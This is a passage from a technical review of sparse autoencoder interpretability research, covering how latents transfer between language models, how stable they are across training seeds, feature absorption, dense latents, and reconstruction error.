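Written descriptions and human labels both depend on what people can put into words. Two other tests avoid this limit. One is to look for a latent in a second language model, and the other is to retrain the SAE and see whether the latent appears again.

### Carrying latents into a larger model

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned maps between the activations of a small model and those of a larger one from the same family. Each map is affine, meaning that it multiplies an activation vector by a matrix and adds an offset. One map, U, turns the small model's vectors into vectors for the larger model, and the other, D, goes the opposite way. If a and b are the two models' activation vectors for the same token, the loss is

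MSE(U(a), b) + MSE(D(b), a) + α MSE(D(U(a)), a) + α MSE(U(D(b)), b)

where MSE is the mean squared error between two vectors. The first two terms are small when each map reproduces the other model's activations. The last two are small when a vector that passes through both maps comes back nearly unchanged. The group set α to 1 and trained the maps on 180,000 web texts.

To test a map, they ran text through the early layers of one model, converted the activations with the map, and used the later layers of the other model to predict the next token. The table gives the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true next token, so lower is better.

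| Model pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

GPT-2 gives the best result, with the small model followed by the larger one doing about as well as the small model alone. Every other combination does worse than either of its two models. For Gemma, the rise from 2.36 to 3.28 means that the typical probability of the true next token is about 2.5 times lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models share many features. That is reasonable, but the maps clearly lose a lot.

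To find a latent of the small model in the larger one, the group applies D to the larger model's activations and then runs the original encoder. Passing the result through the decoder and U gives a complete SAE for the larger model. This transferred SAE leaves 39% of the variance unexplained in GPT-2 medium, compared with 11% for the original SAE in GPT-2 small. It does worse partly because its directions can't span more dimensions than the small model has.

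### Which latents transfer

Chen and colleagues compute a transfer score for each latent. At every token, in both models, they multiply the latent's strength by the amount its direction raises or lowers the model's score for the actual next token. They then correlate the two models' products. A latent scores well if it fires on the same tokens in both models and affects their predictions in the same way.

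This is stricter than predicting whether the latent fires. A latent could fire on exactly the same tokens in both models and still score badly because its direction has a different effect on the larger model's output. The maps also minimise the error over whole activation vectors and aren't fitted to any particular latent, so a low score doesn't show that the larger model lacks the information. In the group's own probing tests, for example, classifiers for code and for a text's language did poorly when moved to the larger model unchanged, but recovered once retrained there on the same latents.

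To separate structural latents from semantic ones, the group had the language model Gemma 2 9B rewrite each sentence five times. The rewrites had to change the meaning completely but keep the grammar, punctuation and function words such as "the" and "and". For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent counts as structural if it fires somewhere in the original and in all five rewrites, and as semantic otherwise. By this rule, a latent for the last comma in a list would be structural, and a latent for food would be semantic.

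Structural latents transfer more consistently. Semantic latents are more polarised and make up most of both the best and the worst scores. The group found this in GPT-2 and similar patterns in Pythia and Gemma. They show the scores only as histograms, without an average for either kind, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The sorting into structural and semantic latents is rough. Chen and colleagues mention that a latent for the word "But" counts as structural because the rewrites keep that word. The opposite error also occurs, since one of their semantic examples fires on words ending in "-bility", which is a matter of form. Some rewrites keep too much of the meaning. All six versions of a sentence about a promo code mention a code or coupon, so a latent for discounts might count as structural.

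A bigger problem is that the rule tends to label frequent latents as structural, whatever they respond to. If each version of a sentence has 20 tokens, a latent that fires at random on one token in ten has a 46% chance of firing in all six versions, while for a latent that fires on one token in a hundred, the chance is about 1 in 27,000. The maps also favour frequent latents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because reproducing directions that vary a lot reduces the squared error most. At least part of the difference between the two kinds could therefore be due to frequency. Comparing latents within frequency bins, as in the embedding ranking, would show how much.

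The group suggests that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, while their representation of grammar stays similar. This is plausible, but the experiment only transfers latents from the small model to the larger one. Testing the idea would require checking which latents of an SAE trained on the larger model have no counterpart in the small one.

### Why embeddings give a different order

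Many of the latents that were hardest to predict from text embeddings were for generic wording. One was for "the" before a general or abstract noun. Chen and colleagues classify a very similar latent, for nouns after "the", as structural, and structural latents transfer most consistently between models.

The results can differ for two reasons. The first is that the inputs contain different information. Any language model has to represent that a noun is likely after "the", because this helps to predict the next token in a text on any subject. Its activations also include a separate vector for each token. A text embedding is a single vector for the whole text, and its training does little to preserve such details.

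The second reason is that Chen and colleagues compare individual tokens, whereas Jiang and colleagues predict whether a latent fires anywhere in a response. If a latent fires in almost every response, there is little to predict at that level, but the tokens it fires on could still match very well between two models.

Giving both inputs the same task could separate these reasons. Llama 3.1 8B could process the Chatbot Arena responses, and a map could convert its activations into those of the 70B model. Max-pooled latents from the converted activations would then predict the same on/off columns that Jiang and colleagues used. If latents for generic wording scored well, the embedding would be the reason they had ranked low.

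Transfer between models also varies a lot among concepts of the same type. Chen and colleagues used directions for different languages to make Gemma 2 9B answer in those languages. The 9B model answered in German 83% of the time with a direction from the 2B model and 85% of the time with its own. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Languages that are more common in web text tended to transfer better.

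### Retraining the SAE with another seed

A latent might also depend on the SAE's random seed, which sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the seed. They then paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

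A match with a cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, very rarely occurs by chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew or more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs that use a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match rate of 93.3% for an SAE with 15 latents.

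Paulo and Belrose also compared nine SAEs on Pythia 160M and found that about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore reappear almost every time and others almost never.

Latents found in only one SAE, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, had lower description scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its similarity to its assigned partner in another SAE was 0.10, and the partner's description was about characters inside longer words. One training run can therefore miss concepts that another finds.

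### Which latents come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual latents recur across SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had a match in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and about 10% were unstable.

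These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's, probably because the dictionaries are smaller and the encoders don't have to match. Letting several latents share a match seems to make little difference, since one-to-one matching gave nearly the same results.

The descriptions of stable and unstable latents differ clearly. Stable latents tend to respond to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings, such as reflexive pronouns or words related to peace. Unstable latents more often respond to spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones. After seeing 50 labelled descriptions of each kind, GPT-5 could tell from descriptions alone whether latents were stable or unstable in 88 of 100 new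 cases.

Latents for grammar seem to be much more stable than latents for spelling. The division into semantic and structural latents doesn't capture this difference, because grammar and spelling both concern form.

Unstable latents also contribute less to the language model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off latents and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often, but switching off the stable latents still worsened GPT-2's predictions far more.

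The directions of unstable latents still lie mostly in a smaller part of the activation space, which is similar from one seed to the next. To illustrate a possible cause of the instability, the group created 100 artificial directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of them in a single plane, and trained SAEs on combinations of them. The SAEs almost always recovered the other 80 directions, but the latents they learned for the plane reappeared across seeds only about 25% of the time. When many directions lie in one plane, different sets of latents can describe nearly the same activations, and the seed affects which set the SAE learns. The group notes that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

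### Guessing stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether statistics from a single SAE can predict which latents are stable. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each value of k, the number of latents active on a token. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither.

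They then trained a logistic regression to separate stable from unstable latents, excluding those that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. They scored it by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results after training on a billion tokens.

| k | Latents that fire often enough | Stable, out of all latents | AUC with six statistics | AUC with frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
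| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | 0.868 | 0.606 |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | 0.863 | 0.678 |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 0.708 | 0.599 |

Dead latents explain only part of the collapse at k = 256. Most latents in these SAEs never fire, but only about 16% of those that do are stable. The large k is probably part of the reason. Sparse descriptions are guaranteed to be unique only if every set of 2k dictionary directions is linearly independent, and this model's 512-dimensional activation space can't have more than 512 independent directions. A k of 256 is exactly at this limit, and SAEs in practice probably have trouble well before reaching it.

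The best single predictor of a latent's stability is neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Averaged over the three seeds at k = 64, crowding alone reaches an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for frequency and 0.869 for all six statistics combined. Latents in crowded regions are more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they assumed that every run would have to find the isolated directions but could learn different directions in a crowded region.

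A latent in a crowded region can match a neighbour of its true counterpart by accident. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the latents fire. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a latent and its second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. The matches therefore seem genuine. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions contain important concepts, to which every run devotes many latents.

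The AUC probably overstates how well the method would work on a whole dictionary, because the test leaves out latents with a match in only one of the two other SAEs. These are likely to be the hardest to classify. The group also used only small models and the same data order for every seed. A classifier trained on Pythia 70M did transfer well to larger Pythia models and somewhat less well to GPT-2.

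Frequency helps predict whether a latent is stable, but its low score shows that it is a weak guide to any particular latent. Paulo and Belrose likewise found many orphans that fire more often than latents shared by all nine SAEs. These results qualify a common summary of this research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that frequent and semantically clear latents tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot.

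### The theory of atomic features

Seed dependence is often taken as evidence against a fixed set of features in a model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the two are compatible. They assume that a model builds its representation of a text x as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where each direction a stands for one atomic feature, each z is that feature's strength, and at most K of the strengths are above zero for any text. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary with m latents recovers every feature whose frequency p satisfies

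p ≥ C · T(m)

Here T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers rarer features. It should still recover the common ones, and SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets.

The researchers tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on text embeddings from two models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. For principal components, the share was usually 0% and never above 15%, so similarity between the collections can't fully explain the SAE matches.

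The theory also predicts that general latents lost as a dictionary grows will eventually return. The best latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries, apparently because latents for longer prefixes took over some of the words. Its accuracy then improved in the largest dictionaries. However, the dip disappeared when the researchers allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, so the limit on active latents, rather than dictionary size, may have caused this splitting.

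The results support the idea that many latents reflect something that isn't specific to one training run. They don't show that the matched latents are atomic, since different SAEs could learn the same combination of concepts. The theory's emphasis on frequency also seems hard to reconcile with the finding that frequency barely predicts stability across seeds. One possible explanation is that training favors the features that most reduce an SAE's error, and how much a feature reduces error depends on its strength as well as its frequency. In Lim and colleagues' tests, a latent's average strength and its contribution to reconstruction both predicted stability much better than its frequency did.

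### Latents that switch off when the text changes slightly

Even with one fixed SAE, a small edit to the text can change which latents fire. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this by adding adjectives to a noun, for example changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel". Typically 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun switched off, and the share grew with more adjectives. If each latent stood for one property, the latents for the shovel should have stayed on and some for yellow should have joined them.

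The researchers saw similar losses in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. This makes it less likely that the losses occur because a specific latent, such as one for yellow shovels, replaces a more general one. Some of the information may still be present elsewhere, since about 60% of the lost latents in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer. This suggests that the model had already represented those properties.

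This kind of instability is separate from seed dependence, since a latent could appear in every retrained SAE and still fail to fire whenever an adjective comes before its noun. The instability also limits how well a summary of a text can predict a latent, because the text can mention a shovel without the latent firing. Max-pooling should reduce the problem, since the latent only has to fire once anywhere in the text, but it may not help when the noun appears only once.

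### What stability shows about the model and about embeddings

A lucky initialisation can't explain a latent that reappears in nearly every run, but the latent could still depend on the training data or the type of SAE, which the seed experiments kept the same. Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence that the language model matters too. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few of the latents were stable, but many had descriptions that scored well. A good description score is therefore weaker evidence than stability that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

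Stability doesn't show that the model uses the latent as a unit. If blue squares are common enough, every run might learn a latent for them, even if the model represents blue and square separately. An unstable latent may still be meaningful. It may be one of several equally good ways to describe the same part of the activation space, or it may represent a real but rare concept that other runs had too few latents to include.

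Nobody seems to have compared stability with predictability from embeddings for the same latents. The closest result is that GPT-5 can successfully guess stability from latents' descriptions, which shows that stability is related to the kind of concept a latent follows. Latents for word fragments are often unstable and may well be hard to predict from an embedding, so more stable latents could also tend to be more predictable.

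However, a latent's predictability and its stability across training runs probably don't agree completely. In SAEs trained on text embeddings, the embedding determines every latent, yet Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that about 30% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had no match in at least one larger dictionary. Those dictionaries differ in size as well as seed, but the result suggests that even a perfectly predictable latent may not reappear in another training run. Stable latents probably aren't always predictable from an embedding either. One of the stable latents in GPT-2 responds to "and" and "or", and an embedding is unlikely to preserve where or how often such words occur.

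A first comparison would take little compute because neighbour crowding can be calculated from the decoder of a single SAE. One could calculate it for every latent in the Llama dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used, then correlate it with the NAP scores within each frequency bin. But crowding is only a proxy for stability, and Lim and colleagues tested it on much smaller models. A direct test would require retraining the Llama SAE with at least one other seed, then checking whether the latents that reappear have higher NAP scores than latents of similar frequency that don't.

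## Concepts that the rankings leave out and the dictionaries miss

The ranking includes only latents that the SAE learned and that fire in some texts but not in others. A concept may therefore be missing because no latent tracks it, or because its latent fires in nearly every text. Other concepts get a misleading score because their latent covers only part of them. An SAE also fails to reconstruct part of each activation vector, and the model may represent other concepts in that part.

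### Concepts with no latent

Jiang and colleagues ran into missing latents while testing whether an SAE can find unexpected combinations of properties in a collection of texts. They planted ten synthetic texts among 990 from the Pile. The planted texts combined properties that rarely go together, such as Croatian with many emojis, or the rules of baseball with slang. To find the combinations, the group compared pairs of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information:

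NPMI(i, j) = log[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts in which latent i fires, and p(i, j) is the share in which latents i and j both fire. NPMI is 1 if the two latents always fire together and 0 if they are independent. The group kept pairs with a high NPMI and dissimilar labels, because links between similar concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", are already obvious.

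The Llama dictionary recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the texts directly found them for only some orderings of the texts. Jiang and colleagues then tried two dictionaries for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. The one with about 65,000 latents recovered some combinations, with a lot more noise, and the one with about 16,000 recovered none. The group thinks the smaller dictionary probably failed because it often lacked the relevant latents, as none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

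A broader latent may not be good enough. Suppose the ten planted texts are all in Croatian, and a latent for emojis fires in those ten and ten others. A latent that fires only on Croatian would have an NPMI of 0.85 with the emoji latent. If the dictionary has only a general foreign-language latent that fires in 100 of the 1,000 texts, the NPMI drops to 0.35. In a later test on real texts, the group used a cutoff of 0.6, which only the Croatian latent would pass.

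Searching the labels isn't a reliable way to show that a latent is missing, because a label may be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a latent that did a task about Italy almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989. Its label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors, so a search for "Italy" would have missed it. A better test for Croatian would be to take a few hundred texts, half of them in Croatian, and check whether any single latent separates the two halves. Even if none does, several latents together might, just as many latents together cover nouns.

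Labels can also be missing. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in the Llama dictionary. They suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features. If so, searching by label would work worst for harmful content, which is one of the things people most want to find.

Whether a concept gets a latent depends partly on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) with groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), they found that a concept's frequency predicts whether an SAE learns it. A later theory by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predicts something similar.

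Whether a concept gets a latent depends on how often it appears in the SAE's training data, which may be very different from how often it appears in the texts under study. Goodfire trained the Llama SAE on chats, so a legal concept might have no latent even if it appears on every page of a collection of court judgments. Even if a rare concept has a latent, the ranking by embeddings may leave it out, because the latent must also pass the 0.5% floor.

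### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced feature absorption to hierarchies of concepts, in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. For example, "short" is one of many words that start with S.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". On "short", both should fire, and the decoder should add their two directions. But the SAE can get the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent if it adds the "starts with S" direction to the direction of the "short" latent. The "starts with S" latent can then stay off on "short", while still looking right on most words.

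Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features whose directions were at right angles to each other. Feature 0 was active in 25% of the inputs, and the other three in 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 active only when feature 0 was, but kept its frequency at 5%. The latent for feature 0 now stayed off whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 combined the directions of both features. The SAE still represented features 2 and 3 perfectly.

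If every decoder direction has length 1 and the penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths, representing an input that has both features with two separate latents gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent along the combined direction needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Averaged over all inputs, using the combined latent lowers the penalty for these two features from 0.30 to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy, but the latent for feature 0 then fires in only 80% of the cases where it should.

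The same incentive exists in SAEs without such a penalty. Jiang and colleagues believe that the Llama SAE uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch. Under a limit like this, each latent that stays off lets another activate, which can reduce the error.

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3, one latent detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", though the model could give that word's first letter. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

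The "short" latent's direction is only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity about a fifth of the main latent's. But on this word it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it contributed about as much along the "starts with S" direction as the main latent usually does. Switching it off damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that lies along "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent was supplying information about the first letter.

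"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't solve it. The measurements cover only first letters, so it is uncertain how common absorption is for topics or writing styles. First letters may be an unusually bad case, because every word is a more specific concept than its first letter, and frequent words often have their own latents.

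Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a general concept into recognisable parts. In one Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. Someone who reads both labels can combine the two. With absorption, it is much harder to notice that the main latent fails to fire on "short", because its label doesn't mention the exception.

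### What a partial latent does to NAP

Absorption can lower a latent's NAP even when the embedding captures the concept perfectly. Suppose 200 of 2,000 test texts mention dogs and the embedding identifies all 200, but the latent fires on a random 140 of them. The classifier can rank those 200 texts first, but can't distinguish the 140 that make the latent fire. Precision therefore stays near 140/200 across them, so AP is about 0.70. The latent's frequency is 0.07, which gives a NAP of (0.70 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07), or about 0.68.

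Absorption isn't random, though. If the 60 exceptions are all texts about poodles, the classifier can learn to rank such texts lower. At the same rates, the training set would have 240 of them, which is probably enough to learn from. The table compares random exceptions with exceptions that the classifier can mostly recognise, assuming that it ranks every exception it recognises below all the texts where the latent fires.

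| Texts where the latent fires, out of 200 with the concept | NAP if the exceptions are random | NAP if the classifier recognises three-quarters of them |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 140 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

How much absorption lowers a latent's score should therefore depend on what absorbed it. An embedding probably separates poodles from other dogs quite well, because a breed is subject matter. It is less likely to record whether a text contains the word "short". A latent for a broad topic could then lose parts of the topic to other latents and still score well, while the score of a latent for a property of words would drop more.

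Max-pooling reduces the effect of missed mentions only if the misses are scattered. A latent that misses 30% of the mentions of dogs at random stays off in only about 3% of texts with three mentions. If its misses are concentrated on poodles instead, it may miss every mention in a text about them.

Jiang and colleagues mention absorption as a caveat to their ranking but don't measure it. One way to measure it would be to have a language model judge which texts contain the concept described by each latent's label, then train the same classifier to predict those judgements. If a latent has a low NAP but the embedding predicts its concept well, the problem lies with the latent or its label.

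### The "living room" latent

A latent can also miss part of a concept in a way that barely affects its NAP. One task in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. One latent in a dictionary of about 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B did this with an AUC of 0.99, and its label described mentions of living rooms. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64.

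Latents that followed accidental patterns in the training data seem to explain little of why a classifier built on eight latents failed in French. Dropping every latent except the most relevant one raised the classifier's AUC by only 0.024, far less than translation had lowered it. The remaining latent fired more strongly on the English phrase "living room" than on any of its translations into 15 languages, and it did not fire at all on the French one.

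The latent may follow only the English phrase, and its label may be too broad. If so, this may not be absorption, which requires another latent to take over part of the concept. The experiment doesn't show whether the dictionary has another latent for the French phrase. Other latents do work across languages, such as a predictable one in the Llama dictionary that responds to "dynamics" and its equivalents.

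A latent like this would probably do well in the ranking by embeddings, even though it misses the concept in whole languages. Most of the texts where it wrongly stays off are in other languages, and embeddings generally make a text's language easy to recognise. The classifier could therefore learn that the latent fires on living rooms in English but not in French, which would give the latent a high NAP. In a collection that is almost entirely English, the label would look accurate too, and nobody would notice the problem until the latent was run on French text.

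### Latents that fire in almost every text

Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They sort the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes:

| Class | What the latents follow |
|---|---|
| Position | How far the token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text |
| Context-binding | The idea under discussion, which differs from text to text |
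| Nullspace | Parts of the activation with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate the model's uncertainty |
| Alphabet | A push towards or away from tokens that start with a certain letter |
| Meaningful-word | The token's part of speech |
| PCA | The directions along which the activations vary most |

Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent in the first ten layers, while the last layers have more latents that shape the output. One alphabet latent in layer 25 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R.

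Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength can't go below zero, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Over a long enough text, such a quantity will probably take both signs, so both latents count as on after max-pooling.

Context-binding latents seem to represent different things in different texts. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by pushing the model towards one latent or the other while it continued a text. A language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

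That fits the idea that these latents have no fixed meaning and stand for whatever the current text is about. The researchers can't rule out that the latents instead follow some general property that is hard to put into words. Either way, a single label won't describe them well, and sorting latents by label would misplace them.

On/off coding hides nearly all of this variety. For example, a latent that marks the start of sentences is on in every text that has sentences.

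If a dense latent is off in only a handful of texts, NAP is defined but extremely erratic. Suppose it is off in four of the 2,000 test texts, so its frequency f is 0.998. A classifier that ranks those four last scores 1. If it ranks three of them last and the fourth first, AP is still about 0.996, but NAP falls to about −0.8, because dividing by 1 − f, which is only 0.002 here, magnifies the difference in AP.

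The training weights don't help either, because they give extra weight to rare firings but not to the rare texts where a very common latent is off. At this frequency, the training set would have about 16 such texts among 8,000. Jiang and colleagues also don't mention a minimum number of test texts in which a latent must be off.

A fairer test for dense latents would be to predict the share of a text's tokens on which each one fires. A latent for verbs might fire in every response, but on 20% of the tokens in a story and 8% in a list of ingredients, and an embedding could plausibly predict that difference. Latents that track position within a sentence would probably require predictions for individual tokens, since every text has beginnings and ends of sentences.

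### Activation that no latent explains

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect. The part that the latents don't explain is the error vector:

e = x − x̂

If the SAE's error vector e were random noise, no method could predict it from the original activation x. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix B to make Bx as close as possible to e, using 150,000 activations from two Gemma models and one Llama model, with a separate fit for each SAE. On about 97,000 other activations, B typically predicted about half of the error vector, and a linear probe predicted over 90% of the variation in its squared length. Across all SAEs and layers, the range was 15% to 72% for the vector and 70% to 95% for the squared length.

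To explain this, they propose that the error has three parts:

e = missing features + dense part + mistakes that the SAE introduces

The missing features are directions that the model uses but the dictionary lacks. The dense part is anything in the activation that isn't a sum of a few directions. The SAE's own mistakes come from latents that fire when they shouldn't or fire with the wrong strength.

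Missing features would make the error easy to predict. Suppose the activation has only two directions, at right angles to each other, and the dictionary has a latent for the first but not the second. The error is then the part of the activation along the second direction, and a matrix that deletes the first direction predicts it exactly. The error's squared length can be predictable too. If a missing feature is either off or on with a fixed strength s, its squared strength is always s times its strength, so a linear probe can compute it. If the missing features are at right angles, their squared strengths add up to the squared length of the error. By contrast, the SAE's own mistakes depend on which latents cross their thresholds, which a linear map can't easily reproduce.

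Several results support this explanation. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant at a given level of sparsity. This would be expected if larger dictionaries add some of the missing features. The group also trained new SAEs on the two parts of one SAE's error. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the SAE trained on the unpredictable part. A language model's predictions were also about five percentage points more accurate when they were based on the labels of the first SAE's latents.

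These last differences are fairly small, so the split between the two parts can't be exact. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that some of the predictable error may come from the dense part. They tested their reasoning on artificial activations with known amounts of noise, and it worked when they built the activations from real SAE directions but not when they used random ones. Missing features plausibly explain a substantial part of the error, but concluding that half of it consists of missing concepts would be an overstatement.

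Enlarging the dictionary may not be enough. Large SAEs have high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones, and the group's extrapolation suggests some predictable error would remain even in very large dictionaries. A better method for choosing which latents fire reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part.

None of this identifies the missing concepts, but the labels from the SAE trained on the predictable error would be a natural place to start looking. One could also run that SAE on the Chatbot Arena responses and rank its latents by NAP alongside those of the original dictionary. If the new latents were consistently harder to predict from embeddings, the original ranking would have made the model's concepts look more predictable than they are.

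### Finding unknown concepts and detecting known ones

Gaps like these have led some researchers to doubt that SAEs are useful. Chanin and colleagues warn that latents may be inherently unreliable classifiers, which matters most when a latent needs to catch every case of biased or deceptive behaviour. Classifiers trained on latents also brought no overall gain in the 113 probing tasks. Peng and colleagues describe a second large comparison, in which Wu and colleagues (2025) tested methods on 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model, beat SAEs at detecting the concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at steering a model's output towards a concept. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

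Peng and colleagues reply that all these tests start from a known concept. The researcher already has "basketball player" or "Golden Gate Bridge" in mind and needs to detect or produce it, which many methods do well. They argue that SAEs are most useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. The concept itself can be familiar. A researcher knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know in advance that it predicts clicks on headlines.

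In one example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Using a method closely related to SAEs, they found that units for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model started the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and experiments that intervened on the model supported the idea. The "rabbit" unit would have been hard to test for without first seeing it in a list of active units.

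Once an unreliable latent has suggested a concept, people or a language model can label the texts for that concept directly, without the latent. The new labels will include any cases the latent missed, and will show if the suggestion was wrong.

Latents can reveal a pattern in a dataset without firing in every relevant text. In 10,000 training examples for the language model Tulu 3, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for hope tended to fire in the responses when latents for mathematics and lists fired in the prompts. A language model given the same data had missed this pattern, which arose because many of the responses to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The group then tested Tulu on new prompts and confirmed that it had learned to use the phrase, even in answers to some coding problems.

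The reply works well for absorption. Suppose a concept appears in 10% of texts and its latent fires on a random 70% of those. The latent's correlation with any outcome that depends on the concept is then about 82% of the concept's own correlation, so a strong relationship would still stand out. Systematic misses could distort the correlation more, but only if the outcome differs between the texts the latent catches and those it misses.

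Labelling the texts can expose a false suggestion, but it can't recover a concept that no latent suggested. Searching for planted combinations is the kind of task for which Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders, and the smaller Gemma dictionary failed at it completely. A wrong label can also hide a real discovery. If the Italy latent predicted an outcome, someone who trusted its label would test whether researchers' names predict that outcome, find that they don't, and discard the finding.

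Peng and colleagues accept that their distinction isn't absolute. They cite some recent successes with known concepts, and mention the opposing view that the most important problems, such as steering a model, start from known concepts. Researchers also can't use the distinction to estimate how much a particular dictionary will miss. They could get a rough estimate by planting a few dozen combinations of different kinds, as Jiang and colleagues did with a handful. Without that estimate, failing to find anything is only weak evidence of absence.
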